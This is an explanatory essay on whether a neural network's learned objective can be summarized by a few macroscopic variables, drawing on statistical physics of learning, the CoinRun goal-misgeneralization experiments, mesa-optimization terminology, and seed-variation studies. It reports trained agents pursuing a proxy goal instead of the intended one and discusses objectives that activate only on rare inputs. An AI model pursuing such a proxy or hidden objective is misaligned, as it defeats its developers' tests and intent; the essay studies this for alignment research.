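# Is a Neural Network's Learned Objective a Macroscopic Variable, or Does It Depend on Microscopic Detail?

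## What would it mean for a learned objective to be a macroscopic variable?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that tend to improve the network's score on some measure, called the training objective. The learned objective is what the trained network actually pursues. It may differ from the training objective, and the difference shows when the network encounters situations that training didn't cover.

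A learned objective might resemble the magnetization of a magnet, a single number that a huge number of atomic arrangements share and that a physicist can use without knowing the arrangement. Or it might depend on fine detail in the weights, so that any short summary of them would omit details that determine the objective.

Access to the detail is not the obstacle. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system, all of them open to inspection: the architecture, which is the form of the function $f(x;\theta)$ with input $x$ and weights $\theta$; the data; the task, a loss $L(\theta)$ that measures performance; and a learning rule, typically

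$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

which moves the weights at each step a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Experimenters can record every weight at every step. But the starting weights are random, and so as a rule is the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different random numbers (different seeds) end at different weights. Whether they end at different objectives is another matter.

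Much of the vocabulary for learned objectives comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. A trained network that does run such a search is a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs. The behavioral objective is a looser notion. It is whatever the system appears from outside to be optimizing, and an observer could in principle recover it by inferring a reward function from the system's behavior. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in this sense, though not a useful one. "Learned objective"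 covers both notions, and some of the disagreement arises because people mean different ones.

Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-objective is "determined entirely by its internal workings". This leaves open whether the objective depends on microscopic detail, because a magnet's magnetization is a macroscopic variable even though its atoms determine it entirely.

### The CoinRun agent

The standard example of a network that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

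Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random accessible places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, and the agents had learned the one the researchers did not intend. The behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

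The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the actor, the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, the rightward direction in the actor and the area just before the wall in the critic. A description of the system's learned objective therefore has to specify which component it refers to.

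The paper also gives a formal test for whether a policy is pursuing a wrong goal or merely failing. Take a trajectory $\tau$, a record of what the policy did in the new environment. One hypothesis treats the policy as an agent with some reward function $R$, the other as a device $d$ with no goal, and each hypothesis averages over its candidates:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d),$$

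where the $\eta$ are prior probabilities. If the intended reward is low and yet the agent hypothesis fits better on average, the policy is pursuing a wrong goal, and Bayes' rule gives each candidate $R$ a probability. Langosco and colleagues computed this for a small grid in which every candidate objective was "reach this square". A policy that kept going to the goal's old location came out as an agent with probability 0.9999. For a policy that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved, the figure was 0.07. In that grid a learned objective is literally two numbers, a row and a column. The experimenters had chosen the list of candidates, though, and they concede that for large environments a useful prior is hard to define and the sums become intractable.

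Later work has mostly confirmed the case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The original experiments had already shown a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. A third team, in *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent that collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than their baseline agent, which collected it in 55.50%. An agent heading for the right-hand end runs into many coins by accident, so the 59.13% shows little success at pursuing the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

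CoinRun is a clear case of a behavioral objective, but it doesn't settle whether anything inside the network should be called an objective. Langosco and colleagues state that a network can pursue a wrong goal without running any internal search, and that they neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

### Spins and magnetization

A cubic centimetre of iron holds roughly $10^{23}$ atoms. In the Ising model, the stripped-down magnet that Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, uses to introduce the subject, each atom carries a spin $\sigma$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. A microstate is the complete list of spins. The magnetization is their average,

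$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i,$$

and a macrostate is the set of all microstates that share one value of $m$. Four spins have sixteen microstates but only five possible magnetizations, and six of the sixteen give $m=0$. With a hundred spins there are 101 possible values, and about $10^{29}$ microstates give zero. For a neural network, the microstate is the full list of weights.

Replacing the list by $m$ is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a shorter one that merges many detailed states. It works so well for magnets partly because the random variations of individual spins mostly cancel. If the spins point up or down independently of one another, $m$ typically differs from its expected value by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is three parts in a trillion for $10^{23}$ spins. It also works because, in the Ising model, a uniform magnetic field enters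 the energy only through the sum of the spins, so two microstates with the same magnetization have the same energy of interaction with that field.

Magnetization is also an order parameter. The physicist Lev Landau introduced the term, and *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions* gives his definition: an observable that is zero in one phase of a material and nonzero in the other. With no external field, a hot magnet has zero magnetization. Below a critical temperature the spins line up, and $m$ takes one of two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. An order parameter can be a single number or a function. Kadanoff mentions the density of a fluid as well as the wave function of a superfluid. This matters for the analogy because an objective is naturally a function that assigns a score to each state of the world.

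Guttenberg, Biehl and Kanai (2016) point out in *Neural Coarse-Graining* that coarse-graining makes some questions unanswerable because it discards the details they depend on. In their account, a good order parameter retains just enough information to predict its own future, and need not predict the future of every particle.

There are also many ways to coarse-grain a system, and most of them are useless. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give the extreme case of grouping every microstate into a single macrostate. The prediction that the system will stay in that macrostate is always correct but gives no information. They instead start from the quantities an observer can measure and cares about, and refine the grouping until the present macrostate predicts the future of those quantities as well as the whole past record would. The observer chooses the quantities, but whether a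 given grouping predicts its own future depends on the system. *Software in the natural world* (2024) states a related requirement called information closure, which means that knowing the micro-scale details does not improve predictions of the macro-scale process made from that process alone. *Emergence* (2025) uses software as an everyday example, because changing a program reliably changes what the hardware does without the programmer having to track individual electrons.

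### Description and prediction

People in this debate often conflate two questions. One is whether a few numbers can describe a trained network's objective. The other is whether a few numbers can predict which objective a given training recipe will produce.

The magnet shows that a variable can describe a system well without being predictable from how the system was prepared. When a piece of iron cools through its critical temperature with no field applied, it becomes magnetized in one direction or the other. The magnetization $m$ then describes the iron very well, but the cooling schedule determines only its size. In Kadanoff's account, the magnetization keeps whatever sign it happened to have at the critical point, and a small accidental excess of up-spins could have determined that sign. A learned objective might likewise be easy to state once the network exists but impossible to predict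 from the training recipe.

The reverse combination is harder to find, because if the objective has no short description, a theory of recipes can at best forecast a statistic of behaviour, such as how often an agent will collect the coin. CoinRun provides some evidence of both a short description and predictability from the recipe. "Moves right" is a short description that remained accurate when the wall became permeable, and the fraction of training levels with a randomly placed coin is one number in the recipe that strongly affects the outcome.

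The distinction also matters in practice. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk about a mathematical theory that relates training data to the structures inside trained models, covers two uses for such a theory: understanding a model after training, and selecting training data that will lead to the desired outcome. Researchers could make progress on one without making progress on the other.

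### What gets averaged

"It all averages out" can mean at least three things. The average may be over the units of one network, over many networks trained with the same recipe, or over the inputs to a single network.

Averaging over units is the closest to the magnet. If a layer has thousands of neurons and each contributes a little to the output, their sum can be steady even though each neuron is erratic. Averaging over networks means training many times with different seeds and taking the mean of some property. Averaging over inputs is what every test score does. An approximate law that Simon and colleagues describe, the neural feature ansatz, happens to connect units with inputs:

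$$W_1^{\top}W_1 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_x f\,\nabla_x f^{\top}\right].$$

Each entry on the left side is a sum over the units of the network's first layer. The right side is an average, over inputs, of how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input. The law is approximate and only partly explained so far, but where it holds, the weights show which input features the network is sensitive to on average.

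Each kind of average can mislead. A sum over units doesn't show whether one unit matters far more than the rest. An average over networks can describe none of them, just as a thousand magnets cooled without a magnetic field have a mean magnetization near zero although every one is strongly magnetized. If half the runs of some training recipe produced coin-seekers and half produced right-movers, the "average objective" would describe neither group. The average over inputs was mildly misleading in the CoinRun replication, where a score of 59% concealed near-indifference to the coin. It can be much more misleading when an objective acts only on a rare trigger, because a kind of input that occurs once in a million cases can change the overall success rate by at most one millionth.

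### Four conditions

"Macroscopic" needs a more precise definition before we can test whether it describes a learned objective. We use the four conditions below to sort the evidence. They don't come from a published source, although the condition on prediction follows the work on macrostates and closure above. In these conditions, $g(\theta)$ denotes the proposed summary of a network's objective.

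1. Many weight settings share one value of $g$.
2. The value repeats across runs of one recipe: with a new seed, $g$ comes out nearly the same.
3. Once $g$ is known, further detail about the weights adds nothing to predictions of behaviour. In symbols, $\Pr(b\mid x,\,g(\theta))=\Pr(b\mid x,\,\theta)$, where $b$ is what the network does on input $x$.
4. This holds on rare inputs too, and not just on typical ones.

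Different weight settings can trivially share an objective. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of a thousand neurons allows more than $10^{2500}$ such rearrangements. They all have the same objective, whatever it is, but we learn little from that. A shared objective becomes interesting when the weight settings differ in how they compute, not merely in how their neurons are numbered.

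Whether a learned objective recurs across training runs is a question about predictability. The sign of a magnet's magnetization can differ between repetitions of the same preparation, but magnetization is still a macroscopic property. Similarly, if different random seeds produced different objectives, that would be evidence against predicting objectives from training recipes, but it would leave open whether a few numbers can describe each trained network.

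The condition on prediction matters most, and applying it requires deciding what counts as behaviour. If $b$ means every keypress, the condition fails trivially, because no summary can predict the frame in which the CoinRun agent jumps, just as no magnetization gives the direction of spin number 4,017. The fair reading defines $b$ at the level at which people talk about goals: where the agent ends up, what it passes by, and which of two things it takes when it cannot have both. But if $b$ is too vague, almost any summary will pass, as with the single all-inclusive macrostate.

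Rare inputs have a counterpart in the magnet. A uniform field acts only on the sum of the spins, but suppose someone could apply a field that pointed up at some atoms and down at others, in a pattern that matched one particular arrangement of spins. The magnet's energy would then depend on the individual spins, and two magnets with the same magnetization could have very different energies. Magnetization is enough for the fields that magnets are ordinarily exposed to, but a network receives far more varied inputs, and some people will choose those inputs on purpose.

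### The two positions

People who expect learned objectives to be macroscopic aren't worried by the number of weights, since engineers make boilers safe without tracking any of the molecules inside. Every run of a training recipe uses the same data and the same loss, and only the random start and the order of the examples differ. It would be odd if something with such large effects as a goal depended on those differences. A goal that governs behaviour in thousands of different levels has to draw on much of the network's computation, so it should survive changes in the parts. If behaviour depended delicately on individual weights, training by small steps would hardly work. Simon and colleagues, who propose a mechanics of learning modelled on physics, collect evidence that networks with different seeds, widths and even architectures come to represent their inputs in similar ways, and more so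 as they grow and perform better. On this view, there is good reason to think that the right few variables exist for a theory of objectives, so the theory need not wait until someone has decoded the weights.

Some people expect fine detail to matter because weights differ from gas molecules. Molecules are interchangeable and were not selected for their effects, whereas training adjusts each weight because of its effect on the output, so a few weights may matter more than millions of others. Training also constrains a network only on the inputs it covers, and many objectives would produce the same behaviour on those inputs. What the network does elsewhere depends on the mechanism that training happened to build, so a label such as "wants the coin" may summarize past tests correctly and still fail in the first situation that matters. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment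 strategies* predicts that a detailed view of how language models compute their outputs would reveal all sorts of coincidences and hacks, and nothing close to "caring about that target" in a way that would still work out well if the models were much more capable. The behaviour that people most want to rule out may also be too rare to appear in any sample, so ARC, the Alignment Research Center, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm itself, without needing an example.

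## Which properties of a trained network become predictable by averaging?

Since the late 1980s, physicists have solved some small models of learning for which the comparison with a magnet holds exactly. In these models, a handful of numbers determine how well a network has learned its task, however many weights it has, and large networks trained the same way usually arrive at the same numbers. In the textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck explain the reason for expecting this. Experience with magnets, liquid crystals and superfluids had shown that collective properties are often "surprisingly insensitive" to microscopic details, and the field's central hypothesis is that learning from examples is another such property.

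### Student and teacher

The basic network in this theory is the perceptron. It multiplies each of $N$ input numbers by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum, $+1$ or $-1$. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights $T$ and supplies the correct answers. Another, the student, has weights $J$ and learns only from $P$ examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and the teacher's answer $\mathrm{sgn}(T\cdot x)$. The components of $x$ are independent random numbers, here Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Theorists let $N$ and $P$ grow while holding the ratio $\alpha=P/N$ constant.

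The length of a weight vector has no effect on the sign of the sum, so both vectors can have length one. The order parameter is then the overlap

$$R=J\cdot T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_iT_i,$$

which is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between student and teacher. It is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Like a magnetization, it is a sum over all the components, and an enormous number of different weight vectors share each value.

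The overlap fixes the student's error rate, and the proof needs only a drawing. The two answers depend on $x$ only through $J\cdot x$ and $T\cdot x$, so we can project $x$ onto the plane that contains $J$ and $T$. Gaussian inputs favour no direction, so the projection is equally likely to point anywhere in that plane. The teacher's answer changes sign across the line perpendicular to $T$, and the student's across the line perpendicular to $J$. These lines cross at the angle $\theta$, and the networks disagree exactly when the projection falls in one of the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full $2\pi$, so the probability of disagreement on a new input, called the generalization error, is

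$$\varepsilon=\frac{\theta}{\pi}=\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

An overlap of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees and an error of about 14.4%. At $R=0.99$ the student still gets 4.5% of inputs wrong.

The overlap determines the rate of errors but not which inputs produce them. If two students learn from separate training sets and both reach $R=0.9$, the parts of their weight vectors that don't align with the teacher are unrelated. Their overlap with each other is therefore about 0.81, and they give different answers on about 20% of inputs. A theory that predicts $R$ predicts both students' scores exactly, but not which of them will fail on a particular input.

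### Why one large network shows the average

$R$ depends on chance, because the examples are random and so, often, are the starting weights. Physicists call $R$ self-averaging if its variance between such random draws vanishes as the network grows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\to 0\quad\text{as }N\to\infty\text{ with }\alpha\text{ fixed}.$$

A single large network then almost certainly has a value close to the average. In the easiest case, an untrained student, the overlap with the teacher has mean zero and variance $1/N$, so with a million weights its magnitude is typically about 0.001.

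For trained students, the explanation comes from counting. Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1987 and 1988 how to consider all possible networks at once and compute the fraction of them that reproduces a given set of examples. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea by sorting students according to their overlap with the teacher. In $N$ dimensions the share of students at angle $\theta$ is roughly proportional to $\sin^N\theta$, which means that nearly all of them lie close to 90 degrees. A student at angle $\theta$ answers one random example correctly with probability $1-\theta/\pi$, and all $P$ examples with that probability raised to the power $P$. The average volume of students that fit all the examples is therefore

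$$V(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{N\big[\ln\sin\theta+\alpha\ln(1-\theta/\pi)\big]\Big\}.$$

The factor $N$ in front of the bracket produces the self-averaging. Students at the angle that makes the bracket largest outnumber those at any other angle by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. With about 5.6 examples per weight, the peak lies at $R=0.9$, which corresponds to 14.4% error. For a network with 1,000 weights, students with 20% error are rarer than students with 14.4% error by a factor of more than $10^{34}$. A learning procedure that picks at random among the students that fit the data will practically never pick one with 20% error.

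This estimate, which Engel and Van den Broeck call annealed, is only approximate because a few unusual training sets can dominate the average of $V$. The exact calculation, which they call quenched, averages the logarithm of $V$ instead. It gives different error rates, but the reason for the concentration is the same. Even in a solvable model, some quantities self-average and others do not, so a theorist has to choose the right one to average.

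The textbook also gives an example of what an error rate can miss. A perceptron with 20 inputs learns to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. Averaged over 1,000 random training sets, its error starts at 50% and becomes small after a few hundred examples, out of about a million possible inputs. The perceptron learns the weights for the leading digits first. Correct weights for the first three digits of both numbers already give the right answer in 15 of 16 cases. The weights for the last digits matter only when the first nine digits of the two numbers match, which happens once in 512 inputs, so examples that would correct them are rare. The error rate on random inputs therefore barely depends on those weights, even though they decide the answer when the first nine digits match.

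### Two teachers that agree in training

So far there has been a single correct rule, and the overlap has measured how well the student learned it. To turn the overlap into a description of an objective, we need a rival rule. Let $T_1$ be the objective that the designers intend and $T_2$ a proxy, in the way that "go right" was a proxy for "get the coin" in CoinRun. Take the two to be unit vectors at right angles, and keep a Gaussian input for training only if both teachers give it the same label. This removes half of all inputs. (The example is made up for illustration, but it needs only the tools above.)

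Write $u=T_1\cdot x$ and $v=T_2\cdot x$. A student $J=aT_1+bT_2$ with positive $a$ and $b$ outputs the sign of $au+bv$. On every training input $u$ and $v$ have the same sign, so $au+bv$ has that sign too, and the student makes no mistakes. This holds for any positive $a$ and $b$ and for any number of examples. With the length set to one, the perfect students are

$$J=\cos\varphi\,T_1+\sin\varphi\,T_2,\qquad 0^\circ<\varphi<90^\circ.$$

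A student with $\varphi$ near zero pursues the intended objective, and one with $\varphi$ near 90 degrees pursues the proxy. On unrestricted inputs, the student disagrees with $T_1$ in a fraction $\varphi/180^\circ$ of cases. All these disagreements fall on the half of inputs where the teachers conflict, so the rate there is $\varphi/90^\circ$. The angle fully determines how such a student behaves, including on inputs of a kind absent from training. The training loss is zero for all these students, so we can't infer the angle from it.

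Which angle results depends on the learning rule. The Hebb rule, one of the oldest, simply adds up all training inputs, each multiplied by its label $y$:

$$J\;\propto\;\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}y^\mu x^\mu .$$

Each example contributes $|u|$ along $T_1$, and for a Gaussian variable this averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. By the same argument it contributes 0.80 along $T_2$. In the other $N-2$ directions the contributions are noise. Once we divide the sum by $P$, the noise has a squared length of about $N/P=1/\alpha$, which gives

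$$R_1=R_2=\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{4/\pi+1/\alpha}}.$$

With ten examples per weight, both overlaps are about 0.68. With unlimited examples they reach 0.707, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The limiting student follows whichever of $u$ and $v$ is larger in absolute value. It disagrees with $T_1$ on 25% of unrestricted inputs and on half of the inputs where the teachers conflict.

This objective is clearly macroscopic, since $R_1$ differs between runs by only about 0.004 with 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples. But it isn't the objective the designers wanted, and their tests won't reveal that if they select test inputs the same way as training inputs. At ten examples per weight, the student gets 2.3% of inputs selected this way wrong, compared with 26% of unrestricted inputs.

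Other learning rules give other objectives from the same data. The perceptron rule, for example, changes the weights only after a mistake. A student that starts at $T_1$, at $T_2$ or at any angle between them never makes a mistake, so its weights never change. In these cases, the starting weights alone determine the objective.

A few conflicting examples would help, but how much also depends on the rule. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the training examples are inputs on which the teachers conflict, labelled by $T_1$. The Hebb rule then gives $\tan\varphi=1-2f$, so with $f=2\%$ the angle only falls from 45 degrees to 43.8. But a student at 45 degrees gets half of the conflicting examples wrong, or 1% of the training set, so a rule that keeps adjusting until the training error is zero has to move the student towards $T_1$. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels improved the agents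 a great deal, which looks more like the second kind of rule.

### When an accident picks the value

The Hebb student ends up midway between the teachers because the training data are symmetric with respect to the two. Even with such symmetry, an order parameter can instead settle at one of several equally good values, and chance microscopic details determine which one, as with the sign of a cooling magnet's magnetization. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

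Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* gives a clear example of this predictability in networks with a hidden layer. The student and teacher networks each have three hidden units. Each unit computes a smoothed step function of its weighted input, and the network's output is the sum of the three. There are nine overlaps between student and teacher units and six among the student units, counting each unit's overlap with itself. In the limit of large $N$, these fifteen numbers obey a closed set of differential equations, so one can calculate the whole course of training without tracking the individual weights.

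The error drops quickly at first, then plateaus near 0.0203 for small learning rates. On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit, so the student's units all do the same job. This state is unstable. Saad and Solla started the student with random overlaps no larger than $10^{-12}$, and the tiny differences among these grow until each student unit copies one teacher unit and the error falls to zero.

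The theory predicts everything here except which student unit copies which teacher unit. The starting weights determine which of the six possible assignments occurs. All six give the same function because the output is a plain sum over the units, so someone interested in the network's behaviour can ignore the assignment.

Averages are least reliable when the hidden units begin to specialize. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated how far a finite network deviates from the equations for an infinite one. As self-averaging requires, the variances of the overlaps are of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, but the prefactor depends heavily on the initial weights. For a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one, keeping the correction to the error below 10% required roughly $N>25\eta$ from an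 asymmetric start and $N>50{,}000\eta$ from a nearly symmetric one, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The corrections diverge as the start approaches perfect symmetry.

Specialization can also appear abruptly as the number of examples grows. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds that student networks trained on a fixed set of examples begin to specialize when the set reaches a critical size. The transition is continuous with two hidden units and a sudden jump with more than two. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), the learning curves for ten hidden units and for a million coincide beyond the critical point, so the macroscopic description there does not depend even on the network's width.

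When the alternatives are different functions, small random differences can determine which one the network learns. A small change to the two-teacher example shows this. Let $T_1$ read only the first input and $T_2$ only the second, and suppose that after Hebb learning a further stage of training reduces the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a common way to favour students that use few inputs, while the student's length is held at one. Among the perfect students this penalty equals $\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi$, which is largest at 45 degrees and smallest at the two ends, so the halfway student is now unstable. If it starts slightly on the side of $T_1$, it moves all the way to $T_1$; otherwise it moves to $T_2$. Both ends have zero training error. The small difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$ left by the random examples, typically less than 0.01 for 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples,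 determines which end the student reaches.

Across many runs, $R_1$ is now close to 1 half of the time and close to 0 the other half. Its variance is about 1/4 and doesn't shrink as the network grows, so the one quantity that identifies the student's objective no longer self-averages. Other quantities still do, such as the larger of the two overlaps, which is close to 1 in every run. The theory can therefore predict that the student will align closely with one of the two objectives, but not which one. A single number still describes the objective of a finished run as well as before.

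Saad and Solla's accident is harmless because the network itself is symmetric, so exchanging two hidden units doesn't change its output on any input. In the two-teacher case, the symmetry holds only on the training data. Exchanging $T_1$ and $T_2$ leaves the correct answer unchanged on the inputs the student trained on but changes it on half of all other inputs. This second kind of accident is the one to worry about, and no amount of testing on inputs like the training data will detect it.

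Perfect symmetry is a special case. A weak magnetic field can determine which way a cooling magnet points, and a slight advantage for one objective would similarly determine which objective a network learns. The CoinRun agents consistently ran to the right across several seeds, which suggests that their training recipe had such a bias. Experiments on real networks are needed to find out how often different seeds lead to different behaviour.

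There can also be many alternative solutions with no symmetry between them. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby's *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992) covers rules that the student network cannot reproduce exactly with any weights. Such problems can have a spin-glass phase, in which many equally good solutions are separated by high barriers. A training run that settles into one solution has little chance of reaching another, and without a symmetry between them there is no reason to expect the solutions to behave alike on new kinds of input.

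### Policies learned from reward

The students above are given the right answer to every training input. An agent that learns from reward gets much less information. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) solved a model of that case in *The RL Perceptron*. The student makes a series of $\ell$ two-way decisions, such as whether to go left or right, and a teacher defines the correct one each time. In the basic version, the student receives a reward only if all $\ell$ decisions were correct. Its weights then change to make the same decisions more likely. This update rule is a simplified form of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

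Two numbers again suffice in the limit of many inputs: the length of the student's weight vector and its overlap with the teacher. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The student gets a single decision right with probability $p=1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, and without penalties for failure the unnormalized overlap $r$ grows as

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,p^{\,\ell-1},$$

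where $\eta$ combines the learning rate and the size of the reward. The last factor accounts for the slow start that Patel and colleagues observed. An untrained student has $p=1/2$, so with 13 decisions it earns a reward about once in 8,192 episodes. Even at $\rho=0.9$ it completes only about 13% of episodes without a mistake. In simulations with 900 inputs the measured curves followed the equations closely.

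Penalties for failure shorten the slow start, but they can also produce two stable end states, one with a high overlap and one with a low overlap. When they do, a student with random starting weights most likely ends in the worse, low-overlap state. In simulations, a chance fluctuation occasionally moved a student from that state to the better one, so the results varied a lot between runs. The theory assumes an infinite network, which has no such fluctuations. In this model of reward learning, the reward scheme can therefore allow two outcomes, and the details of a finite run sometimes affect which one occurs.

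The reward criterion also affects what the student learns. If the student can earn the reward without getting all 13 decisions right, it learns faster at first but ends with a lower overlap. Patel and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent can only move left or right and has to survive for a set time. Averaged over ten repetitions, agents trained with one life learned more slowly than those trained with four but eventually outperformed them. The single-life agents also put more weight on dodging projectiles, which is about the closest this work comes to showing that the reward affects the objective itself. In a second test, using a deeper network and the game Pong, stricter requirements again slowed learning, but the runs were too short to show how well the agents would eventually perform.

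The model cannot represent a student that has learned a different objective, because it contains only one special direction, the teacher's. A student with low overlap is unreliable, since the rest of its weight vector points in directions unrelated to the task. The CoinRun agents, however, were competent at the wrong thing. To represent them, the model would need a second direction that led to the same reward during training, as in the two-teacher example.

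### How far these models are from large networks

Patel and colleagues chose the simplest model they could solve, and they list its simplifications. Actions are binary, inputs are Gaussian noise, the policy network is shallow, and the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next. The last simplification is a serious limitation for studying objectives, because a CoinRun agent that heads right changes every later frame of its game. They expect that the model can be extended to more realistic inputs and more actions.

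Depth is another limit. *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026), a recent introduction to the field, describes the dynamics of learning for networks with a single hidden layer. It distinguishes a "lazy" regime, in which only the output weights are learned, from a feature-learning regime, in which all the weights are. The two-teacher student selected between fixed inputs, but a network that learns its own features can also form its own candidates for an objective. A theory of its goals would have to include that process.

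More complex networks also need more order parameters. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) shows that going from two classes to $k$ replaces the single overlap with a set of $k\times k$ matrices. If student and teacher networks like Saad and Solla's each had 1,000 hidden units, they would have about 1.5 million evolving overlaps. That may still be far fewer than the number of weights, but it is too many for anyone to read as a goal. The theory stays simple only where symmetry makes most of the overlaps equal.

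Some evidence suggests that real trained networks have macroscopic properties beyond their loss. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) converts a trained network into a magnet-like system with one spin per neuron, then measures how much the system's states resemble one another at different temperatures. Ten networks trained on the same task gave similar curves of resemblance against temperature. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the resemblance began to rise only after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so it showed a change that was not visible in those usual scores. Li does not connect this change to any objective, and the networks had only a few hundred neurons per layer.

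The teacher may be the hardest part of these models to carry over to large networks. In every solved model, the theorist wrote down $T$ and so knew which overlap to compute. Nobody has a weight vector for "be honest" or "get the coin" to compare with a language model or a game-playing agent. Even in the two-teacher example, a researcher who had thought only of $T_1$ would measure an overlap of 0.707 and conclude that the student had learned the intended rule imperfectly. Only a researcher who already suspected $T_2$ would see that the student follows both rules equally and makes mistakes only where they conflict.

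## Does repeating the same training produce the same objective?

A direct way to test whether a learned objective repeats is to train networks with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds, and compare their behavior. The CoinRun agents behaved consistently across several seeds. Most of the larger experiments use language and image models, and test whether the networks repeatedly learn a rule or a bias that is hardly a goal in the full sense. These experiments are still informative because their training data, like the CoinRun levels, often fit two rules equally well.

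Performance on the training task varies very little between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of language models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across random seeds. Changing just the starting weights, or just the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation as changing both. But two rules that fit the training data equally well have the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss which rule each network learned.

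### Equal scores, unequal generalization

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, meaning they trained each copy further on a narrower task. The task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples similar to the training examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

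They then tested the networks on HANS, a diagnostic set on which tempting shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy on swapped pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, depending on the seed. Across the whole category of examples that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Results were fairly consistent in the other five main categories of HANS. Even within the variable category, all 100 networks got nearly every passive sentence wrong, a failure due to their shared training recipe rather than the seed.

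*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on data like the training data. Such a pipeline can fail differently with each seed. The paper distinguishes this from a structural failure, in which the data contain a misleading cue that any high-scoring network has to use, so the failure should recur in every run. Its example is a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots.

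As in CoinRun, a training recipe can produce the same one of two objectives every time, even when the data fit both equally well. Getting the same objective from different seeds therefore doesn't prove that the data determined it.

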